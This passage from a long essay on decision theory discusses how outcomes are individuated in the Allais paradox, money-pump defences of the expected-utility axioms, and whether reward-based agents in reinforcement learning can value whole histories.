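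Following the philosopher Lara Buchak, Faria also objects that we can normally infer something about choices in one situation from choices in similar ones, and very detailed outcomes prevent this. Two people with the same utility function might even choose differently because one sees "a million pounds with certainty" where the other sees only "a million pounds". Faria thinks a difference in what people value should appear in their utilities and not in how they perceive the prizes.

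### Broome's rule

In 1991, Broome proposed a limit on which outcomes count as distinct. As Faria presents it, two outcomes are distinct exactly when some difference between them could rationally justify a preference. If rationality requires indifference between them, they count as a single outcome, and the axioms apply to it wherever it occurs.

The bettor who traded her $100 in a circle and ended up with $99 could say in her defense that cash she has bought back differs from cash she never traded. If the notes differ only in their serial numbers, rationality presumably requires her to be indifferent, so Broome's rule doesn't allow the distinction and her preferences are circular after all. If the difference is that she turned down two gambles to get the cash back and might regret it, the rule may allow the distinction.

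Broome's rule does exclude some behaviour, including most of what u would permit. But to apply it, someone has to decide what it is rational to care about, and the axioms don't determine that. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in judging only whether people choose suitable means to their ends, but this rule requires them to judge the ends too. Yudkowsky and his commenters disagreed about whether avoiding regret is a good reason to take the certain $24,000, and under Broome's rule the answer determines whether the Allais choices violate independence.

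Other writers have proposed limits that don't depend on judgements about value. According to Faria, Allais would separate outcomes only by the amount of money, and the economist Mark Machina only by physically observable differences. Amartya Sen would allow any difference in the world outside the mind. Sen's limit seems to exclude the feeling of regret but allow the fact that a person refused a sure prize. Faria finds all three too strict. The philosopher Philip Pettit would separate outcomes whenever they differ in a property that the agent cares about. Pettit's limit excludes very little, since an agent could care about following π.

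Certainty is also a problem for Broome's rule. Many people find 1A attractive because it pays $24,000 however the draw turns out, which is a fact about all its possible results together, not about any single one. Broome replied that comparisons between results affect people through feelings, which they have in each result separately. The loser of 1B feels bad partly because of what she believes would have happened otherwise, but the bad feeling is part of what actually happens to her.

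Schwarz's textbook describes a case where this reply isn't enough. Someone near the end of life faces the Allais gambles. The draw will happen after her death, and the money will go to her children, who will never know how it was decided. Nobody will feel regret or frustration, yet she might still prefer the safe option when there is one. Schwarz would write the outcome as "£0 and incurred avoidable risk", which describes her choice without mentioning feelings.

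Broome faced the same difficulty with fairness, since an unfair allocation is unfair whether or not anyone feels it. He argued that an outcome can have properties that depend on what could have happened. A ship that rots at the bottom of the sea may have been flammable, although it never burned. Faria notes that Broome later stopped treating fairness as a property of outcomes.

When Savage found that his own answers to Allais violated his theory, he convinced himself that he had made a mistake, rather than redescribing the outcomes. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examine his reasoning in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, but they draw on a different part of Broome's work. There, Broome criticises arguments which assume that people can come to satisfy the requirements of rationality by reasoning. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage's reasoning withstands this criticism,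 but deny that it supports behavioural scientists who claim to identify and correct errors in other people's choices.

Savage could ask himself whether anything besides the money mattered to him. But an observer who sees only the choices can't easily tell whether a person made a mistake or cares about something the observer left out.

### The polite guest

Sen argued that the menu can matter to a reasonable person. A polite guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a version with cake, in which someone takes the medium slice when the choices are small, medium and large, but the small slice when the choices are only small and medium.

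These choices break a rule more basic than transitivity. If an agent chooses an option from a large menu, she should still choose it from a smaller menu that contains it. If her choices break this rule, no ranking of the options can produce them. Sen concluded that purely formal conditions on choice can't fully define rationality, because we need to know what the person is trying to do.

If we redescribe the slices as "largest", "second largest" and so on, the guest always takes the second largest. The medium slice is the second largest on one menu and the largest on the other, so it now counts as a different option on each, and the smaller menu is no longer part of the larger one. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription saves the rule here, but only trivially.

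Even if the formal rule excludes no choices here, the description of the guest's behavior still does, so someone who explains her choices by politeness can be wrong. If she always takes the second-largest slice, she should take the third of four slices ordered from smallest to largest, and she should do the same with apples or chocolates. If she takes the largest slice when nobody else is hungry, we learn that her rule was about other people, not size.

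In Sen's other example, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Here too, adding an option she doesn't want changes her choice, but this time she learned something about the acquaintance from the offer. An agent that cared only about end results could respond in the same way. The cake example is therefore better evidence that choices need not depend on end results alone, because the guest has learned nothing new about the cake and ends up with a different slice because of what she would have left for others.

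### What Alice doesn't care about

*Why you must maximize expected utility* contains a similar case. Alice has decided to give Bob, a member of her team, the same large bonus as last year. Then the head of another division asks her to recommend someone for a new project. Bob would love the work and be ideal for it, but Alice needs him on her team. She doesn't recommend him, feels bad about it, and gives him a larger bonus to make up for it. On reflection she thinks this is right. The option of recommending him, which she rejected, has changed her choice between the two bonuses.

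Fallenstein answers that Alice can care about anything she likes, but the theory still applies to the many things she doesn't care about. Suppose she doesn't care what day of the week the request arrived. Then two plans that differ only in the day have the same outcome, and she must be indifferent between them. If Bob's bonus would be larger after a Tuesday request than after a Wednesday one, she has failed by her own standards.

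Her wish must also be about the world, not about whoever is deciding. She may want Bob to get a larger bonus if the company could have moved him to the project and decided not to. Then she should also want him to get a larger bonus if another manager had kept him off the project. If she doesn't, she may be trying to ease her own guilt, and then the restated wish is not the one she has. Fallenstein leaves it to Alice to work out whether the restatement expresses what she means.

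Fallenstein prefers this to a list of forbidden desires, because such a list could easily exclude something important. For example, someone might reasonably object to an AI system that had planned their whole life in advance, in detail, even if its plans worked, but a list might exclude that concern because it seems irrational.

This approach helps an agent that knows what it cares about, but it helps an observer much less, because the observer has to find out what Alice doesn't care about. Requiring wishes to be about the world doesn't exclude u either, because whether a particular person follows π is a fact about the world, and in principle she might want to follow it for its own sake.

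### Giving value to what would have happened

Bradley and Stefánsson think that adding new properties to outcomes explains too little. In their example, two patients need the same kidney and a lottery decides who gets it. They think a theory should show what about the lottery makes the result fair, rather than just label it "fair". Broome also needs a different property for each puzzle, such as regret for the Allais choices and fairness for the kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson deal with both puzzles by using facts about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

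They start from the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which agents assign desirability to propositions, including propositions about their own acts. The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the possible worlds where A is true, weighted by their probability given A:

Des(A) = Σ Des(w) · P(w | A)

Bradley and Stefánsson replace each world w with a list. The first item is the actual world, and the others are the worlds that would have been actual under various suppositions.

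Suppose we toss a coin and give a kidney to Ann or Bob. The coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney. Ann might have got it on tails, or Bob might have got it either way. The actual events are the same in both cases, but say the first is worth 12 and the second 10, and the values are the same with Ann and Bob exchanged. Giving the kidney to Bob whatever the coin shows is then worth 10, and so is giving it to Ann. A lottery that lets the coin decide between them is worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 12 = 12. If only actual events counted, the lottery would be worth the average of 10 and 10, so it could never be better than both of the other options.

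They treat the Allais choices the same way. Winning nothing after a risky choice is worse if the other choice would have guaranteed a prize, and this penalty is for refusing a certainty, not for missing a payoff.

Bradley and Stefánsson drop two assumptions of standard theory. One is ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters, and the other is independence. Samuelson defended independence by pointing out that a coin can't land both heads and tails, so what we would get on tails shouldn't affect how we value what we get on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this is an argument for ethical actualism, not independence. After the coin lands heads, someone might still think it better that Bob would have got the kidney on tails. This preference violates ethical actualism, but it satisfies independence if she holds it no matter who gets the kidney on heads.

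Bradley and Stefánsson also argue that standard theory, as they formulate it, unreasonably requires people to treat what is true as probabilistically independent of what would have been true otherwise. Suppose you know that exactly one of two boxes contains a prize. If you open one and find it empty, you know you would have won with the other, so the two facts are not independent. They acknowledge that this argument depends partly on applying the formula to outcomes that leave out some of what matters. If the theory covers only fully detailed outcomes, they say, their results still hold but have a narrower scope.

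Their own theory keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and adds two conditions. The more important is averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, then "one or the other" can't be better than both or worse than both. They say this keeps the theory from becoming trivial, because agents must satisfy the conditions for every proposition, including those about what would have happened.

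The theory still rules out some attitudes, but it places no limit on the values an agent gives to the lists of worlds. An agent could give 1 to every list in which it actually follows π and 0 to the rest. These values satisfy averaging. The theory gives a better explanation of why someone might reasonably make the Allais choices, but any behaviour still fits it.

### Prizes that no lottery can pay

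Detailed outcomes also cause trouble for the theorems that connect preferences with expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes preferences over every lottery on the set of outcomes. Savage's theorem assumes preferences over every way of assigning an outcome to each possible case, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. These assumptions are harmless when the outcomes are sums of money, since any sum can be the prize on any lottery ticket.

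When outcomes are described in more detail, Savage's theorem can require absurd acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how much someone enjoys lemonade depends on the weather, so the outcome has to include the weather, as in "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". The theorem then requires an act that has this outcome even when the weather is cold.

The outcome "nothing, after refusing a sure $24,000" can't be a prize in 2B, because nobody who chooses between 2A and 2B refuses a sure prize. The penalty r was the difference in utility between this outcome and plain nothing. The standard way to measure r uses lotteries that contain both outcomes, but no menu can offer such a lottery, because a menu either includes a sure $24,000 or it doesn't.

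Savage's theorem also assumes there are acts that give the same outcome in every case, and these can be just as strange. If an outcome includes anxiety about how a gamble will turn out, an act that gave this outcome for certain would leave nothing to be anxious about.

Schwarz considers this a drawback of letting agents care about anything. If some lotteries are impossible, an agent can hardly have preferences about them, so either completeness or most of the other axioms become very implausible. We then lose a popular way of defining utility and a popular argument for maximising it.

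Faria adds that the assumption brings back the original problem. If any outcome can be paired with any case, the agent must also rank versions of the Allais gambles with plain money prizes and no regret, and may make the usual choices there too. This is a problem only if the agent would make those choices. Someone who chose 1A purely to avoid regret would have no reason to prefer it to a version of 1B that couldn't cause regret.

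Broome answered that the expected utility formula can be correct even if the rectangular field assumption is false. The assumption is needed for one proof of the formula and doesn't follow from the formula itself. He also thought a proof without the assumption was probably possible, though Faria points out that he didn't give one.

Jeffrey's theory avoids the difficulty because it uses "either a or b" instead of a lottery between a and b. "Either she got nothing after refusing a sure $24,000, or she got nothing when no sure prize was on offer" makes sense, even though no lottery on a single menu could have both prizes. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences over such propositions can determine desirabilities and probabilities if the preferences satisfy conditions like averaging.

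According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the same preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. This is unwelcome to economists who want to infer beliefs from choices alone, and it may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored the theory. Adding conditions on beliefs, or extending the theory to conditional propositions, can make the probability function unique.

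### Should outcomes exclude the agent's own mind?

A simpler way to avoid impossible prizes is to leave the agent's beliefs, its way of deciding and all histories that didn't happen out of the outcome. Some defenders of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms think the theory requires this. On their view, an agent may prefer honest money to stolen money, because a theft is an event in the world, but not money from a safe choice to the same money from a risky one, because whether a choice was risky depends on what the agent believed and what else might have happened.

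Opponents reply that this exclusion is arbitrary. A mother can care whether her children spend a night afraid of losing their home, so their beliefs can be part of her outcomes. Her own fear is just as real, and it is hard to see why she may count their fear but not her own.

The theorem doesn't require the exclusion either, as long as the agent can rank all the lotteries. Koch and colleagues apply the theorem to outcomes that include what an untried treatment would have done, and Fallenstein allows outcomes that include the agent's beliefs.

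A better argument for limiting what counts as an outcome is practical. If agents may have preferences about every feature of their own decisions, we can't prove much about what they will do. For a similar reason, economists often limit outcomes to the goods people own. With that limit and a few assumptions about what people want, they can derive results such as the law of demand (people buy less of something when its price rises). The limit is useful if people's purchases roughly fit the results, but it doesn't show that someone who also cares about risk or regret is irrational.

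## Can an agent that cares about the path be exploited or fail to keep its plans?

A theory that lets outcomes include regret permits many preferences, some of which could still cost an agent money or lead it to abandon its plans. Yudkowsky designed his switch game to show this for people who make the usual Allais choices. Such a person prefers 2B to 2A, so she pays a penny before the first roll to move the switch from A to B. If the roll is 34 or less, she prefers 1A to 1B and pays another penny to move the switch back to A, which leaves her two pennies poorer with the switch where it started.

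### The price of not being told

Someone who counts regret as part of the outcome plays the game differently. Suppose she has the utilities used earlier, can see both rolls, and incurs a penalty r of 1 for winning nothing when she knows that the other setting would have won. Plan A is then worth 0.34 to her and plan B 0.3365, so she chooses A. She keeps to it after a good first roll, so she never pays to move the switch.

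Suppose the organiser also offers a version of 2B in which he rolls both dice out of sight and tells her only whether she has won. If she loses, she can't know whether A would have won, so the penalty never applies and this version is worth 0.3465. She would give up as much as 0.0065 of utility to avoid seeing the draw.

The fee costs her money, but it isn't a certain loss by her own standards. A player who watches the draw and leaves the switch on B wins the same money on every ticket, without paying the fee. On ticket 34 both players win nothing, but only the one who watched knows that A would have paid. By her own standards, the player who paid not to know is slightly worse off on the other 99 tickets and much better off on ticket 34.

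### A trader who relies on foresight

A player who cares only about money, and still prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A, is more vulnerable to exploitation. Foresight does save her the two pennies, because she can see that she will move the switch back after a good roll and so won't pay to move it beforehand. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that a money pump proves little unless it works on someone who knows all the offers in advance and thinks ahead, since losing to a better-informed trader is no sign of irrationality. He therefore uses a different series of offers.

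Suppose the player already holds 2B. A trader offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses and the first roll is 34 or less, he will offer her a sure $24,000 in exchange for her 1B. She knows that she would accept, so refusing the fee amounts to holding 2A. She prefers 2B to 2A by more than the fee, so she pays. Whatever number comes up, she has less money than if she had turned down both offers and kept 2B.

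In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a similar loss. An agent named Frieda gives up something small to bind herself to the riskier gamble, because she knows that she would otherwise take the safe option later. The loss need not be money. Thoma suggests it might be the ink Frieda uses to sign the commitment.

The regretful player would also pay the trader up to the same 0.0065 if she held the hidden 2B. His offer of a sure $24,000 would reveal that the first roll had gone well. If she turned it down and then lost, she would know what she had missed, so she could not get the hidden 2B back by refusing both offers. The player who cares only about money could not give this reason for paying.

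Allais's own gambles need a more elaborate trap, because someone who makes the two choices Allais described need not prefer either of the parts in which the gambles differ. Gustafsson uses a coin toss. Heads gives the player an 11% chance of $1 million. Tails gives her a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. After the toss, a trader offers to exchange her gamble for one she prefers, for two small fees. If the coin landed heads, she would switch to a 10% chance of $5 million, and if it landed tails, to a certain $1 million. Before the toss, however, she can see that these exchanges would leave her overall chances unchanged, at 5% for $5 million and 50% for $1 million. Since they would only cost her two fees, she pays one fee at the start to avoid them.

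### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that the problem extends beyond these gambles. His proof uses two conditions on an agent's behaviour over time. Dynamic consistency means the agent carries out the plan it earlier judged best. Separability means it considers only what can still happen whenever it chooses, ignoring past risks and missed options. Hammond calls separability consequentialism, but it is not the ethical doctrine of that name. Under some technical assumptions, an agent that satisfies both conditions must maximise expected utility.

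Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, explain how separability and dynamic consistency lead to the independence axiom. Suppose an agent chooses lottery p over lottery q. Now suppose a chance event comes first, giving the agent r with probability 1 − α and the choice between p and q with probability α. Separability implies that the agent still chooses p if it reaches that choice. Dynamic consistency implies that choosing p was also the best plan at the start, so the agent ranks αp + (1 − α)r above αq + (1 − α)r. This is the independence axiom, which implies expected utility if the agent's ranking of all lotteries is continuous.

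The proof also assumes that a plan is exactly as good as a single lottery with the same final probabilities. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption reduction. An agent that violates independence must therefore give up at least one of dynamic consistency, separability and reduction. The regretful player gives up none of them once her outcomes include regret. The hidden 2B and plan B in the visible game pay the same money with the same probabilities, but they are different lotteries over her outcomes.

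### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 that an agent who violates independence has no reason to accept separability. Such an agent never valued the parts of a lottery separately, so it would be strange to start halfway through. In a passage that Thoma quotes, Machina writes that a risk someone has run, but which did not come true, is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", though it is still relevant. A player with this attitude who chose 2B has run a 66% risk of winning nothing by the time she reaches the second stage. She still counts that risk, so she still compares 2A with 2B and leaves the switch where it is.

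Machina's best-known example is a mother who has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. The coin lands heads, for Abigail, and the mother gives her the treat. If she considered only what could still happen, she would face the same choice as before and would want to toss again after every toss.

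Gustafsson interprets the example differently. If the mother cares about fairness, then Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. The mother has no reason to toss again, because she can already have the better of these outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson add that a second toss would be unfair, because a mother who tosses again after heads but not after tails gives Benjamin a three-quarters chance of the treat and Abigail only a quarter.

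Gustafsson includes the past in the outcome, so the mother's utilities distinguish a fair result from an unfair one, and independence still holds. Machina can describe the outcome as just who has the treat, but he lets the risks the mother has already run change how she ranks the remaining lotteries, and independence fails. The mother does the same thing under either description, but in the staged Allais draw the regretful player takes the sure $24,000 while Machina's agent stays with B.

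| Player in the visible staged draw | After a good first roll | What she would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money, no foresight | moves the switch from B to A | each move of the switch |
| Cares only about money, with foresight | chooses A | fixing B in advance |
| Outcomes include regret (r = 1) | chooses A, as planned | not being told how the draw went |
| Still counts past risks, or always keeps to her plan | stays with B, as planned | nothing |

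Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that past risks could matter in this way to someone who makes the Allais choices out of regret or a dislike of risk. Whatever happened on the first roll, she can remove all risk and all future regret by taking the sure prize. They think she should take it, and plan to take it, even if she would choose 2B in a single draw, which means giving up reduction.

They also claim that she should prefer to choose after the first roll, but with r = 1 she should prefer to choose before it. Choosing afterwards is worth 0.34, and choosing a hidden 2B beforehand is worth 0.3465. The comparison is the same if the penalty is for refusing a certainty, even when she sees every roll, because if she chooses 2B before the first roll, she never has a certainty to refuse.

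### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen gave another answer in 1990. An agent he calls resolute considers the whole series of choices at the start, adopts the best plan, and then follows it without asking at each step what it would now prefer. It can choose 2B, later turn down the sure $24,000, and pay the trader nothing.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, defends this answer. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before discovering that consistent geometries exist without it. The post accepts Hammond's theorem but points out that it shows independence to be sufficient for avoiding exploitation, not necessary. An agent that violates independence can still avoid exploitation by a trader who waits for it to change its mind, as long as it never does.

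This is correct about resolute agents, but the post goes too far in claiming that foresight alone also protects an agent that violates independence. The agent pays the trader to leave 2B alone only because she foresees her later choice.

The writer's main example is also less helpful than it seems. It comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. If each bet multiplies its wealth, the agent acts as though utility were the logarithm of wealth. If each bet adds to its wealth, utility is simply wealth. The writer infers that the agent violates independence, because its utility function depends on its environment, and that it avoids exploitation by being resolute. But within either environment, the agent maximises the expected value of one fixed function of wealth, so it satisfies independence there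 and is never tempted to abandon its plan.

The writer defends the Allais choices by arguing that a large prize shared by both options is a safety net, which makes it reasonable to take more risk with the rest. But people who make the Allais choices do the opposite, playing safe when the shared prize is a million and taking the risk when it is nothing. The shared prize also doesn't help someone whose ticket doesn't pay it. The writer also appeals to the loser's knowledge that he could have had a certain million, but that is about the outcome, so it is no reason to drop independence.

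Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in general, and his objection depends on how the agent keeps its plan. If it acts against its present preferences, it acts against everything it now cares about, because those preferences are supposed to include all of that. If it changes its preferences to suit the plan, it escapes the money pump only by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. If adopting a plan makes it unable to deviate, it has an option that the original problem didn't contain, and the trader could charge enough for that option to make it unattractive.

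### Weaker forms of separability

Gul and Lantto agree with Machina that full separability is too strong a requirement, but they think an agent should satisfy something like it. Suppose an agent finds p and q equally good and could have either immediately, but takes a path on which it may later choose between them again. If it gets that chance, it has no new options to be elated about, and its favourites are still available, so it has nothing to be disappointed about. Gul and Lantto therefore require that p still be a best choice if it was one at the start.

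They also consider an agent that can work out each later choice separately. Suppose a commuter thinks that driving if it rains and cycling if it is sunny is as good a plan for Monday as taking the bus if it rains and walking if it is sunny. Then driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny should be just as good. A further condition lets the agent use a different utility function for each decision problem, as long as it uses the same one throughout that problem.

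Gul and Lantto prove that each of these conditions is equivalent to a property called betweenness, provided the agent is dynamically consistent and has a continuous ranking that favours better chances. Betweenness means that if the agent finds p and q equally good, it finds every mixture of them equally good. This is weaker than independence and allows the Allais choices. Gul's theory of disappointment satisfies betweenness, so an agent whose β is above 0.65 can make those choices and still meet all the conditions. It stays with B after a good first roll. It may do so because a certain $24,000 was not among its options at the start.

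Machina's mother violates betweenness because she prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to either child. Gul and Lantto suggest that her case depends on fairness in allocating something indivisible and is less relevant to rational choice under risk.

### A money pump for each axiom

Gustafsson also uses money pumps to defend axioms other than independence, including transitivity. The bettor prefers $100 in cash to a raffle ticket, the ticket to the bet, and the bet to the cash. Foresight lets her avoid the usual series of swaps, but a trader can rearrange his offers. He first offers to go away if she pays him $1. If she refuses, he will offer the ticket for her cash, and if she refuses that, he will offer the bet. She would accept the bet at the last step because she prefers it to the cash. Foreseeing this, she would accept the ticket, which she prefers to the bet. She therefore pays the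 $1, because she prefers $99 in cash to the ticket. She could have kept all $100 by refusing every offer. If her preferences stay the same when the sums change slightly, a longer series of offers can make her pay over $1,000,000.

This argument covers strict cycles. To rule out failures of transitivity that involve indifference, Gustafsson needs further premises, including completeness.

Gustafsson's defence of completeness concerns someone who can't rank A against B, or against B−, a slightly worse version of B. She may turn down B and then accept B− when her only alternative is A. Her preferences allow this but don't require it, so Gustafsson adds the premise that a rational agent takes precautions, choosing B at once if she might otherwise end up with B−. She would also avoid the loss, still without ranking A and B, if she kept to her plans unless she preferred to break them, but Gustafsson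 sees nothing irrational in breaking a plan that one doesn't prefer to follow.

The argument with the trader who charges for leaving 2B alone supports a form of independence that forbids reversals. The full axiom also forbids someone who prefers 1A to 1B from being indifferent between 2A and 2B. For that case, Gustafsson slightly reduces the prize in 1A and 2A, so that the agent still prefers 1A to 1B but now prefers 2B to 2A. This is a reversal, so the trader can charge her as before.

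Continuity is the hardest axiom to defend with a money-pump argument. Someone who refuses any risk of death for an extra chocolate bar will pay the same fixed amount to remove a risk of death, however small. The trader collects the money in return for almost nothing, but he still gives something up, so Gustafsson calls this almost a money-pump argument. The argument is also less convincing if death really is infinitely worse than losing a chocolate bar.

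Critics object that money pump arguments would condemn even expected utility maximisers, who seem vulnerable to an endless series of offers. A trader offers more money at every step, but takes it all back and charges a fee if the agent never stops accepting. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight can't be rationally required to accept every offer, because it would see at the first step that refusing was better. He concedes that the agent must pass up a sure gain wherever it stops, but it doesn't have to pay the trader.

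These defences depend on limiting what an agent may care about. Otherwise, the bettor could say that having $99 after paying off a trader is a worse outcome than having $99 any other way. Gustafsson uses a version of Broome's rule to exclude this. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having kept a plan or having fallen for a money pump, because the missed opportunity is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this is a substantial restriction on what people may want. It is also easier to accept for those two concerns than for regret, because the regret that the loser of 1B will feel tomorrow is not a sunk cost today.

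### Are lotteries ends or means?

Thoma thinks that whether Frieda has gone wrong depends on why she prefers one lottery to another. She may value some lotteries as ends, or she may value them only as means to their outcomes. (Thoma uses "separability" in her title for the independence axiom and related rules, not for Hammond's condition.)

If lotteries are ends, Frieda has done nothing irrational, because she pursues each aim while she has it. At the start she wants to hold the riskier gamble. After the first stage, when that gamble no longer exists in its original form, she wants the sure prize. Hammond's argument would require her later choice to serve both her earlier and her present aims, and Thoma finds no single account of her ends that would justify this requirement. Frieda may have to compromise between the two aims, but she doesn't have to change her preferences to remove the conflict.

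Treating lotteries as ends also weakens rules that nearly everyone accepts. Someone with a strong enough desire for security might choose a safe option that gives her less than the alternative whatever happens, because she wants to know in advance what she will get. If that desire is one of her ends, a theory about choosing good means gives no grounds for criticising it.

If lotteries are only means to outcomes, Frieda's payment is a real failure, because it leaves her with less in every case. But she can correct it without accepting independence. Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies, deciding whether to give up 40 of them for a coin toss that might win 100. Either choice seems a reasonable way to pursue cookies. If an agent's desires for outcomes permit either choice, Frieda doesn't have to act on her later preference for the sure prize. She can take the riskier gamble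 anyway and avoid paying to bind herself.

Gustafsson would object that acting against a preference is irrational, but this assumes that the agent's preference between the lotteries already expresses what she cares about. On Thoma's account, if it does, the lotteries are among the agent's ends and her original behaviour needs no correction. Thoma's argument implies that satisfying independence is one good way to avoid certain losses, but is not required.

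The regretful player doesn't need this defence, because she satisfies independence once her outcomes include regret. But Thoma points out that we can imagine an agent who cares only about money and still makes the Allais choices. Adding regret to that agent's outcomes would misdescribe it.

### Giving value to chances

Bradley and Stefánsson treat chances as valuable in themselves. They suggest that a 50% chance of getting something can be worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. On this view, the mother's coin toss is better than simply giving the treat to one child, because two 50% chances are together worth more than one certainty.

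They test this idea on a case with three people. An official can give a good to Robbie for certain, or toss a coin to decide which of two other people gets it, at a small cost to the winner. Suppose the official prefers the toss because it is fairer. Once the coin has landed, an official who looked only at final benefits would give the good to Robbie to avoid the cost. An official who foresaw this would have no reason to toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the toss has already benefited both of the others by giving each a chance, and that switching to Robbie would take this benefit away. The official keeps to the plan because it is still the best option.

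Whether this official violates separability depends on how much of the history the outcome includes. The official violates it if the outcome includes only who gets the good, but satisfies it, at least formally, if the outcome also includes the chances people had.

The official also has a reason to avoid information, since the toss is fair only if the official decides who gets heads without knowing how the coin landed. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that if it is reasonable to want fair chances, avoiding this information doesn't prove irrationality. The regretful player can give a similar answer, but her reason is weaker because her ignorance only spares her regret, whereas the official's makes the procedure fair to other people.

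New information can also give someone a good reason to choose differently than she would in a single draw. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red, whose chance is exactly one third, than on black, whose chance could be anything from zero to two thirds. Then they learn that the drawn ball is not green. Red's chance could now be anything from one third to one, so red no longer has the advantage of a known chance. A person who expects this news can plan for it. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore give up reduction in this case, as they do for the Allais choices, but they give up separability for the fair coin.

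### Avoiding predictable regret

In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) restates his earlier argument in terms of regret, though he doesn't mean the feeling. He takes an example from Savage, who used it to explain why he corrected his own answers to Allais. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. But if he already owned the car, he would not spend $93.85 on a radio. Buying it with the car would therefore be a mistake he could recognise in advance, which Hammond contrasts with the bad luck that can follow a good decision.

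He then considers every finite decision problem that one can construct from a given set of consequences. He asks which preferences between pairs of options could explain an agent's behaviour in all these problems as the avoidance of predictable mistakes. They must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy independence and a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle. (According to that principle, someone who would prefer an option whether or not an event occurs should prefer it without knowing whether it will occur.)

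The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a more permissive test. Behaviour is irrational for a person if, after seeing an analysis of her choices, she would want to have chosen differently or would choose differently in future. Slovic and Tversky's subjects were divided in their final answers, which suggests that the Allais choices may be rational for some people and not for others by this test. Hammond finds it more compelling to ask whether people would regret the consequences of their choices than whether they would regret following an axiom.

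He treats the feeling that Bell, Loomes and Sugden describe as part of the consequence, so utility can depend on it. His theorem therefore doesn't show that the player with r = 1 is irrational. But, like Savage's theorem, it assumes that any consequence can appear in any decision problem, and "nothing, after refusing a sure $24,000" can appear only where a sure $24,000 was on offer. Gustafsson similarly recognises that some of the decision problems in his money pumps may no longer be possible once outcomes describe the other options. Neither argument can then fully establish independence for an agent whose regret depends on what it turned down, although an agent with a fixed penalty r satisfies the axiom anyway.

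## Can an artificial agent's goals be defined over histories?

People who build an artificial agent have to specify what it should maximise, so they have to decide what its outcomes include. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, designers usually attach a numerical reward to each step and have the agent maximise the expected total. This total gives every history a value, but some ways of valuing histories can't be expressed as a total of step rewards. For example, the rewards can't include a penalty for refusing a sure gain that applies only if the agent later loses, unless the state at the time of the loss shows that it refused.

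### Markov decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has five main parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

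A history is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its value, called the return, is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Suppose an agent goes from a red room to a blue room whatever it does, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. Write u(1, 2) for the value of pressing 1 in the red room and 2 in the blue one. If u is a return, it is the sum of one number for each room, so

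u(1, 1) + u(2, 2) = u(1, 2) + u(2, 1)

Now suppose the designer wants the agent to press a different button in each room and doesn't mind which comes first. Then u(1, 2) and u(2, 1) must be equal, and both must be higher than u(1, 1) and u(2, 2). This contradicts the equation, so no Markov reward expresses the goal.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. It proves that each method allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever that is, and the state is its position (x, y). The difficulty is clearest if the agent may start in any cell, because all four directions must then be equally good from every cell. But the position doesn't show which way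 the agent came, so turning at every step is just as good as going straight.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies for a small environment, typically with four states and three actions. They then checked whether any reward would make exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward could do this for some of the tasks. The share of such tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

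Some of their tasks instead fail because two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so a utility function over histories can't distinguish them either. The economics graduate's regret depended on a difference of this kind.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of the expected total of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences make this reward hypothesis true. They begin with preferences over probability distributions on finite histories of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and the designer can reward each step t after a history h with

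r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

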